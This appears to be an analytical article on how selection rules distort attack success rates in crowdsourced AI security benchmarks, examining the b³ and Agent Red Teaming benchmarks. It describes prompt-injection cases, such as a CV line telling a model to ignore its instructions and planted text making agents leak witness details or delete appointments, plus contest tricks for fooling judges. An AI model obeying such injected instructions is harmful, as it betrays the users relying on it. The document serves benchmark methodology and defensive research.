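# Selection bias in AI security benchmarks built from a small fraction of crowdsourced attacks

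## How a pool of attacks becomes a benchmark

Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses before someone hostile does. NIST, the US standards agency, defines the AI version in its glossary entry *artificial intelligence red-teaming* as a structured effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities, often in a controlled setting and with the developers. The targets are mostly large language models (LLMs), which generate text, and agents, which are LLMs that can also use software to do things such as read email, run code and buy things. Since 2023, much of this work has taken place in public contests, where hundreds or thousands of people compete to make models misbehave and the organisers record hundreds of thousands of attempts. The organisers keep a few hundred or a few thousand of these as a benchmark, a standard test for other models. The meaning of a score on that test depends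 heavily on which attempts they kept.

Most of the attacks are prompt injections, pieces of text that make a model follow an attacker's instructions. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who asks an LLM whether a CV meets the job's requirements. The candidate has hidden a line in the CV that tells the model to ignore its earlier instructions and approve him. This injection is indirect because the candidate has no access to the recruiter's system and reaches the model through a document it reads. An LLM processes its whole prompt as one stream of text, with no built-in boundary between the developer's instructions and the contents of the CV, and David C thinks developers may never fully fix this weakness.

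The usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attacks that succeed. An ASR is hard to interpret without knowing which attacks count and how many tries each one gets. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) critique a published comparison in which one method reached 89% and another 31% on the same model. The two figures measure different things, because the first method sampled 392 responses to each request and selected the most promising, while the other had only one. An attack that works 1% of the time has about a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 independent tries (1 − 0.99^392).

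Organisers also have to decide whether each attack succeeded. Sometimes a program can check, for instance by looking for a forbidden payment in the agent's log, but often they use an LLM judge, a language model that reads the output and gives a verdict. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) ran eight automated evaluators, including LLM judges, over the same 1,040 responses from two models and got ASRs from 1.9% to 7.7%. Their own hand labels gave 4.2% for one model and 5.0% for the other. The evaluators did not all agree on which model was more vulnerable. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared LLM judges with 6,642 human labels and found that the judges' false positives often inflate the ASR, especially for attacks that work by sampling a great many responses. If the true rate is α, and the judge catches a share t of the real successes and wrongly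 passes a share f of the failures, the reported rate is tα + f(1 − α). Chouldechova and colleagues give a case in which two models both have a true rate of 50% and the judge is right 80% of the time on each, yet the reported rates are 60% and 46%.

### From attempt to benchmark item

An attempt is one try by a participant, successful or not, and the pool is all the attempts in a contest before any selection. Organisers' choices shape the pool before the contest starts. HackAPrompt, an early contest that Schulhoff, Pinto and colleagues (2023) describe in *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt*, offered three models. The organisers expected GPT-3 to draw the most attempts because it was well known, less defended than ChatGPT and the default in the menu. It drew about 56,000 of the 560,000 attempts, while ChatGPT drew 277,000 and FlanT5-XXL, a Google model, drew 228,000. The organisers attributed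 this to double points for success on ChatGPT and a separate $2,000 prize for the best entry using Flan, though some contestants said Flan was also easier to fool on the early challenges. The scoring formula also penalised length, so the pool leans towards short attacks.

Later organisers have tried to reduce this steering. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a contest in which each participant saw the models under random labels and sorted by label, so the default choice was close to random. Participants could still switch to any model. Prizes also influence what participants submit. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest that split $171,800 partly by the number of successful attacks and partly by speed. A participant in such a contest who finds a template that works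 has good reason to keep reusing it with small changes.

The wording of the brief also affects how often attacks succeed. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) took the instructions from five real exercises, had a model rewrite them into 45 versions, and gave every version to the same automated attacker, for a total of 22,500 attacks on five models. Attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions included worked examples and 14.4% when they didn't. They succeeded less often when the instructions defined the harm (15.1%) than when they left it undefined (18.7%). Changing the kind of harm named in the brief shifted the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24, compared with about 1.31 for changing the model under attack. The examples and definitions were not varied separately from the rest of the text, so something else in the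 text may explain those two effects. The attacker was also a program, not a person, but all five original texts were written for people, and it would be surprising if people ignored them.

In Dziemian and colleagues' contest, 464 participants made 271,588 attempts against 13 models, not counting exact duplicates (the same text against the same model in the same scenario). Participants saw the model's response before deciding whether to ask for a verdict, and they asked for one 67,634 times. They are therefore a strong first filter. In the HackAPrompt contest, 7.7% of the prompts in the practice area worked, compared with 83.2% of those that contestants chose to submit.

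Of the 67,634 submissions, 8,648 passed the judges. Some of these will be judging errors. *Agentic Security* (2026) uses Bayes' rule to show that the rarer real successes are, the larger the share of errors among the attacks that pass. The organisers then applied their selection rule, the procedure for choosing which attacks enter the benchmark, and were left with 2,679. They published 95 of those, about one attempt in 2,900.

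### What the score estimates

Let p(a,m) be the chance that attack a works on model m in one try. LLMs choose their words partly at random, so the same attack can work on one try and fail on the next, and p is often between 0 and 1. A benchmark is a selected set of attacks, S. The share of attacks in S that succeed when run on model m estimates the average of p(a,m) over S.

The score estimates only the average of p over the selected attacks. This can differ from the average over the whole pool and from the success rate of real attackers, which is an average of p weighted by how likely they are to use each attack, including attacks that nobody in the contest thought of. Running every selected attack a hundred times instead of once makes the estimate of the first average much more precise, but does not reduce the difference between that average and the other two.

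In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), NIST makes a related distinction between benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the fixed set of questions in a test, and generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider universe of similar questions. Generalized accuracy carries more uncertainty, and in NIST's data some pairs of models differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Ordinary test questions arguably resemble a sample from that wider universe, but selected attacks represent only the attacks that would have passed the same filter, and wider error bars do not make them represent the whole pool. Chouldechova and colleagues propose that evaluators write down the threat model, including the distribution of goals an attacker might have, before computing any rate.

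The size of the shift follows from a short identity. Let s(a) be the chance that the selection rule keeps attack a. In a large pool,

average of p over the kept attacks = average of p over the pool + Cov(s, p) / average of s.

The covariance, Cov, measures how strongly the rule favours attacks that work on the model being scored. If the rule does not depend on anything related to success, the covariance is zero and the benchmark reproduces the pool's success rate. Any rule that favours attacks that succeed on one model raises the scores of all models that share that model's weaknesses, by different amounts.

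### Four selection rules

Bazinska, Mathys and colleagues (2025) built the b³ benchmark, described in *Breaking Agent Backbones*, from attacks that had succeeded in an online hacking game. They reran each attack on all seven collection models (the models that participants attacked while the pool was growing) and kept those with the highest average score, 0.1% of the pool. An attack that works very well on one model but on no others is unlikely to be selected.

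Under a quota, the organisers instead keep up to a fixed number of successful attacks for each model. Zou and colleagues took up to five for every pairing of model and scenario, after a second pass with a stricter LLM judge, and Dziemian and colleagues took up to nine. The benchmark then includes attacks that succeeded against each collection model, although a very robust model may have too few to fill its quota.

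The simplest rule is to keep the attacks that succeeded against one model. Small projects commonly do this, often without anyone thinking of it as a rule. One practitioner interviewed for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) built a dataset by keeping only the prompts that had drawn a reply an automated safety classifier judged harmful.

The strictest rule, better known from question sets than from attacks, keeps an item only if every model tested fails on it. Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, screened out questions that leading models could answer. This filter also lets through questions whose official answer is wrong, because a model that answers them correctly is counted as failing.

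### One pool, several verdicts

An invented pool of 1,000 attacks is tried on two models, X and Y. Of these attacks, 900 are weak and work 2% of the time on either model. Another 60 exploit a quirk of X and work 50% of the time on X but 2% on Y. The last 40 are general and work 30% of the time on both. With one try per attack, the pool ASR is 6.0% for X and 3.1% for Y.

Suppose the organisers try every attack once on X and keep those that succeed. They can expect to keep 60, of which 18 are weak attacks that succeeded by luck, 30 exploit the quirk, and 12 are general. If they rerun these 60, about 32% succeed on X and 7.6% on Y. Suppose instead that the organisers know each attack's true average success rate across the two models and keep the top 40. The general attacks average 30% and the quirk attacks 26%, so the benchmark consists of the 40 general attacks and both models score 30%. The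 other two rules give results between these. The table shows the expected results for each rule. For the quota, the organisers also try every attack once on Y, then draw 30 successes from each model, counting an attack twice if it appears in both draws.

| What enters the benchmark | Attacks kept | Score of X | Score of Y | X relative to Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole pool | 1,000 | 6.0% | 3.1% | 1.9 times |
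| One success on X | 60 | 31.6% | 7.6% | 4.2 times |
| Equal quotas of successes on X and on Y | 60 | 23.1% | 10.2% | 2.3 times |
| Success on both X and Y | about 5 | 30.4% | 24.1% | 1.3 times |
| The 40 highest averages | 40 | 30.0% | 30.0% | equal |

So the same pool makes X look four times as vulnerable as Y, or equally vulnerable, and nobody has made a mistake or cheated.

In the pool, attacks on X work 6% of the time, but someone who sees only the 60 attacks that succeeded on X might conclude that the rate is about a third. This is survivorship bias, the error of judging a whole population from the members that passed a filter. It affects both models, but X more than Y. The score of X is more than five times its pool ASR, and the score of Y is about two and a half times its pool ASR.

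The uneven part comes from attacks on X's quirk, which make up 6% of the pool but half of what the organisers kept. The benchmark has overfitted to X, in the sense that it contains far more weaknesses peculiar to X than to any other model. If Y is a new model that nobody attacked during collection, its low score partly reflects that nobody looked for its quirks. The pool is already biased in this way before the selection rule is applied. If the participants had spent their month on Y instead, the pool might have contained 60 attacks on a quirk of Y, and the pool ASRs would have been reversed.

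The success rate on X also falls, from 100% to 32%, when the organisers rerun the 60 selected attacks on the unchanged model. Selecting on the first trial favoured both strong attacks and lucky ones, and the luck does not carry over, so the 18 weak attacks go back to working 2% of the time. Statisticians call this regression to the mean, and its size depends on how random the outcomes are. The rerun rate is the share of selected attacks that succeed again on the model they first beat. When the rule is one success on X, s(a) is p(a,X), and by the identity above the rerun rate equals the pool ASR plus the variance of p divided by the pool ASR. If every attack worked either always or never, the rerun rate would be 100%. HackAPrompt scored its entries with the models' randomness set as low as it would go, so contestants could count on a tested prompt to work again. Dziemian and colleagues reran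 their 2,679 attacks on current agents and found that many failed on the model they had beaten. Even for the Claude and GPT families, which did comparatively well, they report only that half or more succeeded again. Some of the original successes may have been false alarms by the judge, which need not recur on a rerun.

The first rule has the advantage that averaging over several models and runs reduces regression to the mean, though it does not eliminate it. The exact tie in the last row of the table depends on distinguishing a true average of 30% from one of 26%. With five runs per model, chance variation would obscure that difference, many quirk attacks would be selected, and X would again look worse than Y. Reliably separating the two kinds of attack would take hundreds of runs per attack.

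To get the tie, the organisers also had to discard the 60 attacks that work best on X, which are the ones an attacker targeting X would most want. If an attacker makes ten independent tries with the best attack in the pool, the chance of at least one success is 99.9% on X and 97.2% on Y. By that measure, both models are highly vulnerable, and the choice between them hardly matters.

### Why organisers select at all

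One reason not to use the whole pool as the benchmark is the number of agent runs it would take. Dziemian and colleagues ran their benchmark on 15 models to measure transfer, meaning how often an attack that beat one model (its source) also beats another (its target). With 2,679 attacks, that takes about 40,000 agent runs. Using every attempt in the pool would have taken about 4 million, which they call impractical.

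Most of those 4 million runs would also have been nearly useless. In the contest, 0.5% of attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model, and 1.0% against Claude Sonnet 4.5. Distinguishing two such rates at the usual standard of two standard errors would take roughly 2,400 random attempts on each model. A set of strong attacks can separate robust models with far fewer runs, and a low score on weak attacks is poor evidence that a model will withstand a capable attacker. Contests are run for this reason too. In *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a part of NIST, argues that real adversaries keep looking for new attacks and tailor them to the target, so security tests have to keep changing.

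The remaining reasons concern publication more than measurement. Anyone who has a working attack can use it, and a developer who has the test items can train a model to resist those items and little else. Zou and colleagues planned a private leaderboard for both reasons. Bazinska and colleagues removed their strongest attacks from the public dataset. The 95 attacks that Dziemian and colleagues released had all succeeded against Qwen, an open-weight model, and failed against every closed model tested. These precautions are sensible, but they also mean that an outsider who tests a new model on the public attacks is using a different and weaker set than the one that produced the published ranking.

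## The b³ benchmark: 210 attacks chosen from 194,331

The rule that gave X and Y the same score in the invented pool averaged each attack's score over several models and kept the best attacks. Bazinska and colleagues used a version of this rule to choose the attacks in b³, the "backbone breaker benchmark". They work at the AI security company Lakera, ETH Zürich and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. The backbone is the LLM inside an agent, as distinct from the software around it, and they want b³ to help developers choose one. Their October 2025 paper ranks 31 models, and the version they presented at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, covers 34. The paper's main findings, such as that reasoning generally makes a model harder to attack, come from comparing models on this one set of attacks, so they depend heavily on whether other attacks would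 have given the same ranking.

### A game with ten targets

The attacks come from a closed trial of Gandalf: Agent Breaker, an online game in which players try to make ten simulated applications misbehave. They might try to get a cycling coach to reveal its confidential instructions, or a corporate messaging assistant to email all employees in the chief executive's name. In four of the applications, the player types the attack into the chat. The other six involve indirect injection, such as planting text in a travel website so that a holiday planner passes a phishing link to its user, or in a court filing so that a legal assistant emails protected witness details to an outsider.

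The organisers recruited 947 users and randomly assigned each one to one of seven models: Mistral Large, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet or Claude 3.5 Haiku. Users kept the same model throughout. In HackAPrompt, contestants chose their own targets and most avoided GPT-3. Random assignment prevents this, and also stops the best players from all choosing the model they find easiest or most prestigious.

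The pool is still uneven. Players needed more than 75 points out of 100 to unlock the next difficulty level, so players attacking a weak model presumably got further and wrote more of the attacks on the harder levels. The leaderboard ranked all players together, whichever model they had. Clearing the browser's cache or changing device started a new session (there were 2,400 sessions in all), and the paper does not say whether a new session could bring a new model.

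### Freezing the agent

Bazinska and colleagues test models with what they call threat snapshots, which reproduce an agent's situation at the moment an attack reaches its LLM. This is possible because an LLM keeps no memory between calls, so the input for each step contains all the context it has, including the developer's instructions, the conversation so far, the documents and the list of tools. To build a snapshot, the researchers write out this input in full, mark where the attacker can insert text, and define a score from 0 to 1 for how closely the output matches what the attacker wanted. To use it, they insert an attack, call the model and score the output. The test doesn't carry out the agent's actions, such as sending an email, and doesn't need most of the agent's software.

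Using snapshots makes the tests repeatable and means they need few resources, but it limits what the benchmark can contain. An attack that builds up over several steps does not fit in one snapshot. The authors argue that one could split it into several, but concede that this may be difficult for a long attack. A snapshot also does not measure how likely a poisoned document is to reach the model.

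Each of the ten applications comes in three versions, or levels, which makes 30 snapshots. L1 has minimal security instructions. L2 has a more elaborate prompt and, where relevant, more harmless text around the attack. L3 is L1 plus an LLM judge, which is the same model that is under attack. According to the public code's documentation, Inspect Evals' *b3*, a veto from this judge sets the score to zero.

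Each application has 21 attacks, and the authors run every attack five times at every level. If s is the score of a single output, the vulnerability score of a model m is

V(m) = (1/30) Σ over snapshots [ (1/21) Σ over attacks [ (1/5) Σ over runs s ] ].

Since every snapshot has the same number of attacks and runs, V is the simple average of 3,150 scores. A lower V means a more secure model.

V differs from an ASR because s allows partial credit. For the messaging assistant, s is the average of three match scores, for the sender, recipient and body of the email. An email with the right sender and recipient but a completely wrong body scores 0.67, which raises V even though the attack would have failed in the game. A V of 0.5 can mean that half the attacks score 1 and the rest score 0, or that every attack scores 0.5.

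The authors avoided using LLM judges to score the game because players could have attacked the judge instead of the application. Most of the scores come from matching words, which removes that source of false positives but allows others. For the holiday planner, the score depends on how much of the phishing link appears anywhere in the reply, so a model that repeats the link to warn the user would score the same as one that recommends it. An attack that reliably drew such warnings would get a high average score and could well end up in the benchmark. The paper does not report how often this happens.

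The paper gives each V a 95% confidence interval, calculated by resampling the five runs of each attack while holding the attacks and snapshots fixed. The interval therefore covers only the randomness in the model's outputs. With 3,150 outputs, it can hardly be wider than ±0.02. If the 210 attacks are treated as a sample from some larger set, and their average scores have a standard deviation of 0.3 (an assumed figure), the interval becomes about ±0.04. Some of that extra error is common to all models and cancels in a comparison between two of them. Even so, the published intervals apply only to what NIST calls benchmark accuracy and don't indicate how a model would do on attacks outside the set.

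### Choosing the 210

Of the 194,331 unique attacks in the pool, 10,935 (5.6%) had scored above 75 in the game. The authors reran each of these on all seven collection models and averaged its scores over models and repetitions. For each combination of application and defence level, they kept the seven attacks with the highest averages. If an attack made the top seven at more than one level, they added the next on the list so that each level contributed seven different attacks. Seven attacks for each of 10 applications at three levels gives 210, or 1.9% of the 10,935.

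The reruns covered only attacks that had already succeeded against the model their author was assigned. If a player assigned Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote an attack that failed there but would have worked on the other six models, it was never tried on them and could not be selected. An attack written against a weak model was therefore more likely to reach the averaging stage than an equally good one written against a strong model. The restriction is understandable, since rerunning the whole pool would have taken about 1.36 million calls per repetition instead of 77,000.

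The 210 attacks have a mean score of 0.56 across models and levels, while the attacks the authors released publicly average 0.18. Some of the difference may be luck. The authors do not say which runs the 0.56 comes from. If they used the same runs to pick the attacks, regression to the mean would lower the score on fresh runs. Averaging over seven models should keep this effect small, and it could not plausibly account for a threefold difference.

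In its launch post, Lakera describes the 210 attacks as "the most representative, high-signal examples" in the data. "High-signal" is fair, but the attacks are not representative, because the authors chose them for being unusually effective and about 94% of the pool had failed. Infosecurity Magazine's *Open Source “b3” Benchmark to Boost LLM Security for Agents* misstates the size of the pool as 19,433 attacks, omitting the last digit of 194,331.

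### What averaging removes

An attack that works every time on one collection model and 15% of the time on the other six averages 0.27. An attack that works half the time on all seven averages 0.50. b³ is therefore likely to include the second attack and leave out the first, even though the first is twice as effective against that one model.

The rule is less effective against weaknesses that several related models share. Three of the seven collection models come from OpenAI, two from Anthropic, and one each from Google and Mistral. An attack that works every time on the three OpenAI models and 15% of the time on the other four averages 0.51, close to the mean for the attacks in b³. So b³ could still contain many attacks that work mainly against OpenAI's models. Averaging within each developer first and then across the four developers would reduce that attack's score to 0.36.

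This affects how to read the ranking, because the top two models, Grok 4 (0.20) and Grok 4 Fast (0.25), come from xAI, and no player attacked an xAI model. They may really be the hardest to attack, but they may also have benefited because nobody had looked for their particular weaknesses. Coming from a developer whose models no player attacked is clearly not enough for a good score, since this is also true of DeepSeek R1 (0.47), GLM-4.5-Air (0.51) and Qwen3-32B (0.59). Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which players did attack, scores 0.29. (All these scores are with reasoning.) Differences between models can evidently outweigh any such advantage, but it might still decide the order of models with similar scores.

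### Checks on the ranking

Bazinska and colleagues were aware that their choices might have shaped the result, and they built the ranking again in several other ways. To compare rankings they used Spearman's rank correlation, written ρ. If d is the difference between a model's places in two rankings of n models, and there are no ties, then

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1)).

Identical rankings give 1, reversed rankings give −1, and unrelated ones give about 0. The table lists what they changed and how the new ranking compared with the published one.

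| Check | What the authors changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Large | 21 attacks per level instead of 7, or 630 in all | Most of the ranking preserved |
| Stratified | One attack per application, level and collection model, again 210 in all | Most of the ranking preserved |
| Exclude | No model's score counts the attacks that players first wrote against it | No change in the ranking |
| Low quality | No attack that scores above 0.75 on any model, then the usual selection | Most of the ranking preserved |
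| Max | Only the best attack on each snapshot counts | No strong effect on the ranking |
| Variant | Ten new snapshots, with attacks rewritten to suit them | ρ = 0.75 |
| Re-adapted | The original snapshots, with the rewritten attacks converted back | ρ = 0.57 |

They also found that the collection models had similar average scores to models that nobody had attacked in the game. From these results, they conclude that the ranking is robust, that attack quality affects it more than anything else they varied, and that they did not overfit to the collection models.

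The exclude check is the most direct answer to the charge of overfitting. If GPT-4o scored poorly because players had spent weeks attacking it, leaving out the attacks they found against it should have improved its position, but it did not. This is evidence about the 210 attacks, but the selection rule had already made the result likely. An attack that averages 0.56 over seven models must average at least 0.49 on the six it was not written for, even if it always succeeds against the seventh. The rule had therefore already removed most attacks that worked much better on their source model than on the others, so the check could not measure their effect. The check also leaves out only the attacks found against the model being scored. GPT-4o still faces the attacks that players wrote against GPT-4.1, so the check would not remove a bias against OpenAI's models as a group.

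In principle the stratified set is a better test, since it guarantees an equal number of attacks from each collection model. The paper does not say how the authors picked the one attack for each combination. If they took the one with the highest average score over all seven models, as the rest of the procedure suggests, then attacks peculiar to one model are missing from this set too. Picking the attack with the highest score on its own source model instead would show how much these model-specific attacks matter.

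The max check comes closest to modeling a real attacker, who needs only one attack that works. But it takes the best of the 21 attacks the authors kept for each application, and the best attack on a given model may be among the thousand or so successful ones per application that they dropped.

Some of the agreement also comes from overlap between the sets. The large set should contain almost all of the original 210 attacks, which make up a third of it, and the exclude and max checks use no new attacks. Every set in the table also comes from the same 947 people playing the same game against the same seven models. If these players rarely tried some kind of attack, perhaps because it takes special software or several days of work, that kind is rare or absent in all the sets. The rankings will then agree even if including more attacks of that kind would have changed them greatly.

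The checks also compare only the order of the models, so ρ would still be 1 if every score fell by half. The scores themselves depend on the selection, as the difference between 0.56 and 0.18 shows.

### Probably seven models

Only the variant and re-adapted checks use altered versions of the players' attacks. The authors made ten new snapshots with the same or similar ways of delivering an attack but different goals, and had GPT-4.1, one of the collection models, rewrite the attacks to fit them. Rewritten attacks are weaker than attacks a person has honed for a target. To separate the effect of rewriting from the effect of the new snapshots, they had GPT-4.1 convert the attacks back and ran them on the original snapshots.

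The paper does not state how many models these two results rest on, but its percentages suggest seven. To show that 0.75 and 0.57 are high correlations, Bazinska and colleagues say that about 97% of random rankings would have a correlation below 0.75 and about 90% would have one below 0.57. These shares depend on the number of models, because a random ranking of a few models can easily resemble another by chance. With seven models, the shares are 96.7% and 90.0%, matching the reported figures. With 31, more than 99.9% of random rankings would fall below 0.57, and still more below 0.75. Six or eight models without ties cannot produce a ρ that rounds to 0.75, and with nine or more the percentages are too high.

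So the two results probably rest on seven models, most likely the seven collection models. This is an inference from the arithmetic, and the authors have not confirmed it. They may instead have ranked all 31 models and got the percentages wrong. But using only seven would have been a reasonable way to save money, since a full run on all the paper's models costs thousands of dollars, according to Lakera's guide to running b³.

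If the inference is right, the evidence from these checks is thin. One random ranking in ten would match the published ranking at least as well as the one from the re-adapted attacks does, which misses the usual standard of one in twenty. Among seven models, swapping the first with the third, the second with the fourth, and the fifth with the seventh gives a ρ of 0.57 and leaves only the sixth in place. The checks would also include no new models, although the treatment of new models most needs checking. The paper plots all its correlations beside a single distribution for random rankings, so the other checks in the table may rest on the same seven models.

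If the authors did use all 31 models, chance doesn't plausibly explain the agreement, but a ρ of 0.57 still corresponds to a typical shift of about eight places. In either case, the re-adapted result is hard to reconcile with a robust ranking, because many models changed rank when only the wording and strength of the attacks changed and the applications and attackers' goals stayed the same. The authors take the result as a sign that good attacks matter more than the choice of snapshots. If they used only seven models, the difference between 0.57 and 0.75 is too small to establish this.

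### Attacked and unattacked models

On average, the models used to collect the attacks and the models that weren't have similar vulnerability scores. Bazinska and colleagues read this as a sign of "no strong bias" in the data collection.

The comparison could easily miss a moderate bias. The paper's 19 scores for models with reasoning have a standard deviation of about 0.11. If that is typical, the difference between the average of seven models and the average of 24 has a standard error of nearly 0.05, so a bias of less than about 0.1 would be hard to tell from chance. Seven of the 19 scores lie between 0.25 and 0.31, so a shift of 0.1 could move a model in that group past the other six.

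The two groups also differ in ways unrelated to the game. The unattacked models include newer ones, such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and many open-weight ones, which the authors found to be less secure overall. If the collection models happen to be somewhat more secure than the rest, that could hide an unfair penalty on them. A cleaner test would be to rerun the selection seven times, each time leaving out one model's players and its scores, and measure how far that model's V falls when it is treated as new. The authors already have the data for this, since they ran every successful attack on every collection model.

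### The public attacks

Lakera withheld its strongest attacks and published a set of weaker ones in a dataset whose name ends in "weak". The dataset has 630 rows, which is consistent with 210 attacks because Inspect Evals includes each attack once for each of three defence levels. The public benchmark therefore seems to be the same size as the private one, but with much weaker attacks.

Inspect Evals provides a script for reproducing the paper's results exactly, but it can't do so with only the public attacks. The average score on the public attacks is 0.18, which is lower than the 0.20 that Grok 4, the most secure model in the paper, scored on the private ones. A developer who tests an ordinary new model on the public attacks and compares its score with the published ranking could therefore wrongly conclude that it is the most secure model.

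The safe way to use the public version is to run it on the older models too and compare only results from that version. The models may still rank differently than they did in the published results. Of the checks in the table, the low-quality set is probably the closest to the public version, and the authors say that attack quality affected the ranking more than any other feature of the selection.

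## The Agent Red Teaming benchmark: equal quotas of attacks from 22 models

A quota keeps attacks that work on only one model, unlike the rule behind b³. Gray Swan, a company that runs red-teaming contests, and the UK AI Security Institute used a quota to build the Agent Red Teaming benchmark (ART), which they introduced in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*. Anthropic has since used versions of ART to report how well its new models resist prompt injection. The attack success rates have fallen from near 100% to single digits in about a year, partly because the test changed.

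### A contest with 968 targets

From 8 March to 6 April 2025, almost 2,000 people attacked agents built on 22 models. The organisers hid the models' names and released 44 scenarios in four weekly waves. In one scenario, the agent acts as a medical clerk with access to 100 patients' records, and the attacker tries to read someone else's records. In another, the attacker hides text in an event listing to make a calendar assistant delete all its user's 2025 appointments.

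Gray Swan's (2025) per-model counts total 1,797,957 chats and 62,137 successes, an ASR of 3.5%. Participants needed about 15 chats per success against the weakest model, Llama 3.3 70B, and 68 against the strongest, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking (a setting in which the model reasons at length before it answers).

The main leaderboard ranked participants by their number of "unique breaks" and then by speed. The top five all finished with 924. Since 924 is 21 × 44, a unique break was probably a pairing of one model with one scenario, and these five people had probably broken every pairing that counted. Two of the 22 models joined late, which may be why the maximum was not 968 (22 × 44). Other prizes went to the first person to break a given pairing. Reusable attacks paid best under these rules, and Zou and colleagues describe families of nearly identical attacks that each covered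 at least five scenarios. One template, with only the harmful request changed, broke 58% of the scenarios on Gemini 1.5 Flash and 33% on Llama 3.3 70B.

Participants also found ways to satisfy the judges without doing what the scenario asked. One task was to make an agent write in French, which its instructions forbade, and a participant passed by having it repeat "week-end" 100 times. Another task was to make a sales agent knowingly overcharge for insulin. A participant told the agent that the insulin was ten times as concentrated, so the agent charged ten times as much, a fair price given what it had been told.

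### Five attacks from every pairing

Zou and colleagues filtered the successful attacks with a stricter LLM judge. It scored each conversation from 1 to 10, with instructions to choose the lower score when in doubt, and its prompt excluded tricks like the insulin one. They then took up to five of the remaining attacks for each pairing of model and scenario. With 22 models and 44 scenarios, the maximum was 4,840 attacks. They got 4,700 (97%), which is 7.6% of the successes and 0.26% of the attempts.

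The quotas were easy to fill because every model had failed in every scenario at least once in the contest. The five leaders alone could have supplied 4,620 attacks, with each leader contributing one attack for each of 924 pairings. The paper mentions no limit on attacks per participant and no removal of near-duplicates at this stage, so the five attacks in a pairing may be versions of one idea. The benchmark could therefore contain far fewer than 4,700 independent attacks, and a developer could greatly lower a model's score by blocking one popular template.

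A successful attack on a robust model was much more likely to enter the benchmark than one on a weak model. The table uses Gray Swan's counts and assumes each model filled its quota of 220 attacks.

| Model | Contest ASR, per chat | Successes in the contest | Share of them kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 6.5% | 4,951 | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 2.4% | 2,415 | 9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking | 1.5% | 1,613 | 14% |
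| o3 | 2.5% | 349 | 63% |

Attacks on Llama 3.3 70B make up 8% of the successes in the pool but less than 5% of the benchmark. Attacks on o3, which was added late and attacked few times, make up 0.6% of the successes but nearly 5% of the benchmark. A random sample of the successes would mostly have contained attacks on weak models, because weak models fail more often.

Balance between the models and the chance to throw out false successes are good reasons for dropping the other 92% of the successes. Cost is a poorer one, because running every success on the same models would have cost perhaps $13,000 to $20,000, well below the $171,800 in prizes. That estimate scales up in proportion from the roughly $1,000 reported for the model runs in the transfer experiments.

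### From a few per cent to nearly everything

In the contest, 1.5% to 6.7% of chats with each model ended in a successful attack, according to the paper's slightly different counts. On the benchmark, attacks succeeded in 20% to 60% of scenarios with one try per scenario, depending on the model, and in nearly all of them with 10 to 100 tries.

With one try per scenario, the expected share of scenarios broken equals the average success rate of the selected attacks, with each scenario weighted equally. The jump from a few per cent to 20% or more is therefore mostly due to selection.

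Further tries push the figure towards 100%. If each try had an independent 20% chance of success, ten tries would break 89% of scenarios. The benchmark has about 107 attacks per scenario, so an evaluator who makes 100 different tries uses nearly all of them, and the result shows only whether any of them works. That is worth measuring if the attacker is persistent. But the preprint's introduction describes the attacks as having a "100% attack success rate", which a reader could easily take to mean that each one always works. The abstract of *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* as published at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, has "near 100%".

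### Which attacks worked again

Zou and colleagues reran the attacks from 14 of the models on all 14. For multi-turn attacks, they kept the conversation up to the final reply, including the source model's earlier answers, and had the target model continue from there. The target could therefore start from a conversation in which another model had already partly complied, which may have made some attacks transfer better than they would for an attacker starting a new conversation.

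Attacks often failed when rerun on their own source model, even though all of them had passed the contest's judging and then the stricter judge. The rerun success rate was 31% for o1, 33% for o3, 58% for GPT-4o and 60% for Claude 3.5 Haiku, and it averaged 48% over the 14 models. Some of the loss is regression to the mean. But if all attempts had been equally good, the rerun rate would have matched the contest's attack success rate, which was 1.5% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking. That model's rerun rate was 37%, so the selection found much stronger attacks than the typical attempt.

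Attacks found on Llama 3.3 70B succeeded 50% of the time when rerun against it. Attacks found on o3 succeeded against it 56% of the time, and those from GPT-4o and Grok 2 58%, so its own quota was among the weaker sets of attacks against it. Many poor attacks succeed once against a weak model, and its quota is then sampled from a pool that includes them.

The same pattern holds across the whole table of transfer rates. The next table gives averages of those rates for five of the models, excluding each model's attacks on itself.

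| Model | Rerun rate on itself | How often its attacks beat the other 13 | How often the others' attacks beat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking | 37% | 38% | 15% |
| o3 | 33% | 38% | 15% |
| GPT-4o | 58% | 36% | 28% |
| o3-mini | 58% | 27% | 42% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50% | 15% | 54% |

Attacks found on robust models transfer best. Part of the difference in the middle column is an artefact, because only the attacks from Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking are scored on Llama 3.3 70B, which is an easy target. On the other 12 models, the attacks from Claude succeed 37% of the time and those from Llama 16%, so most of the difference is real.

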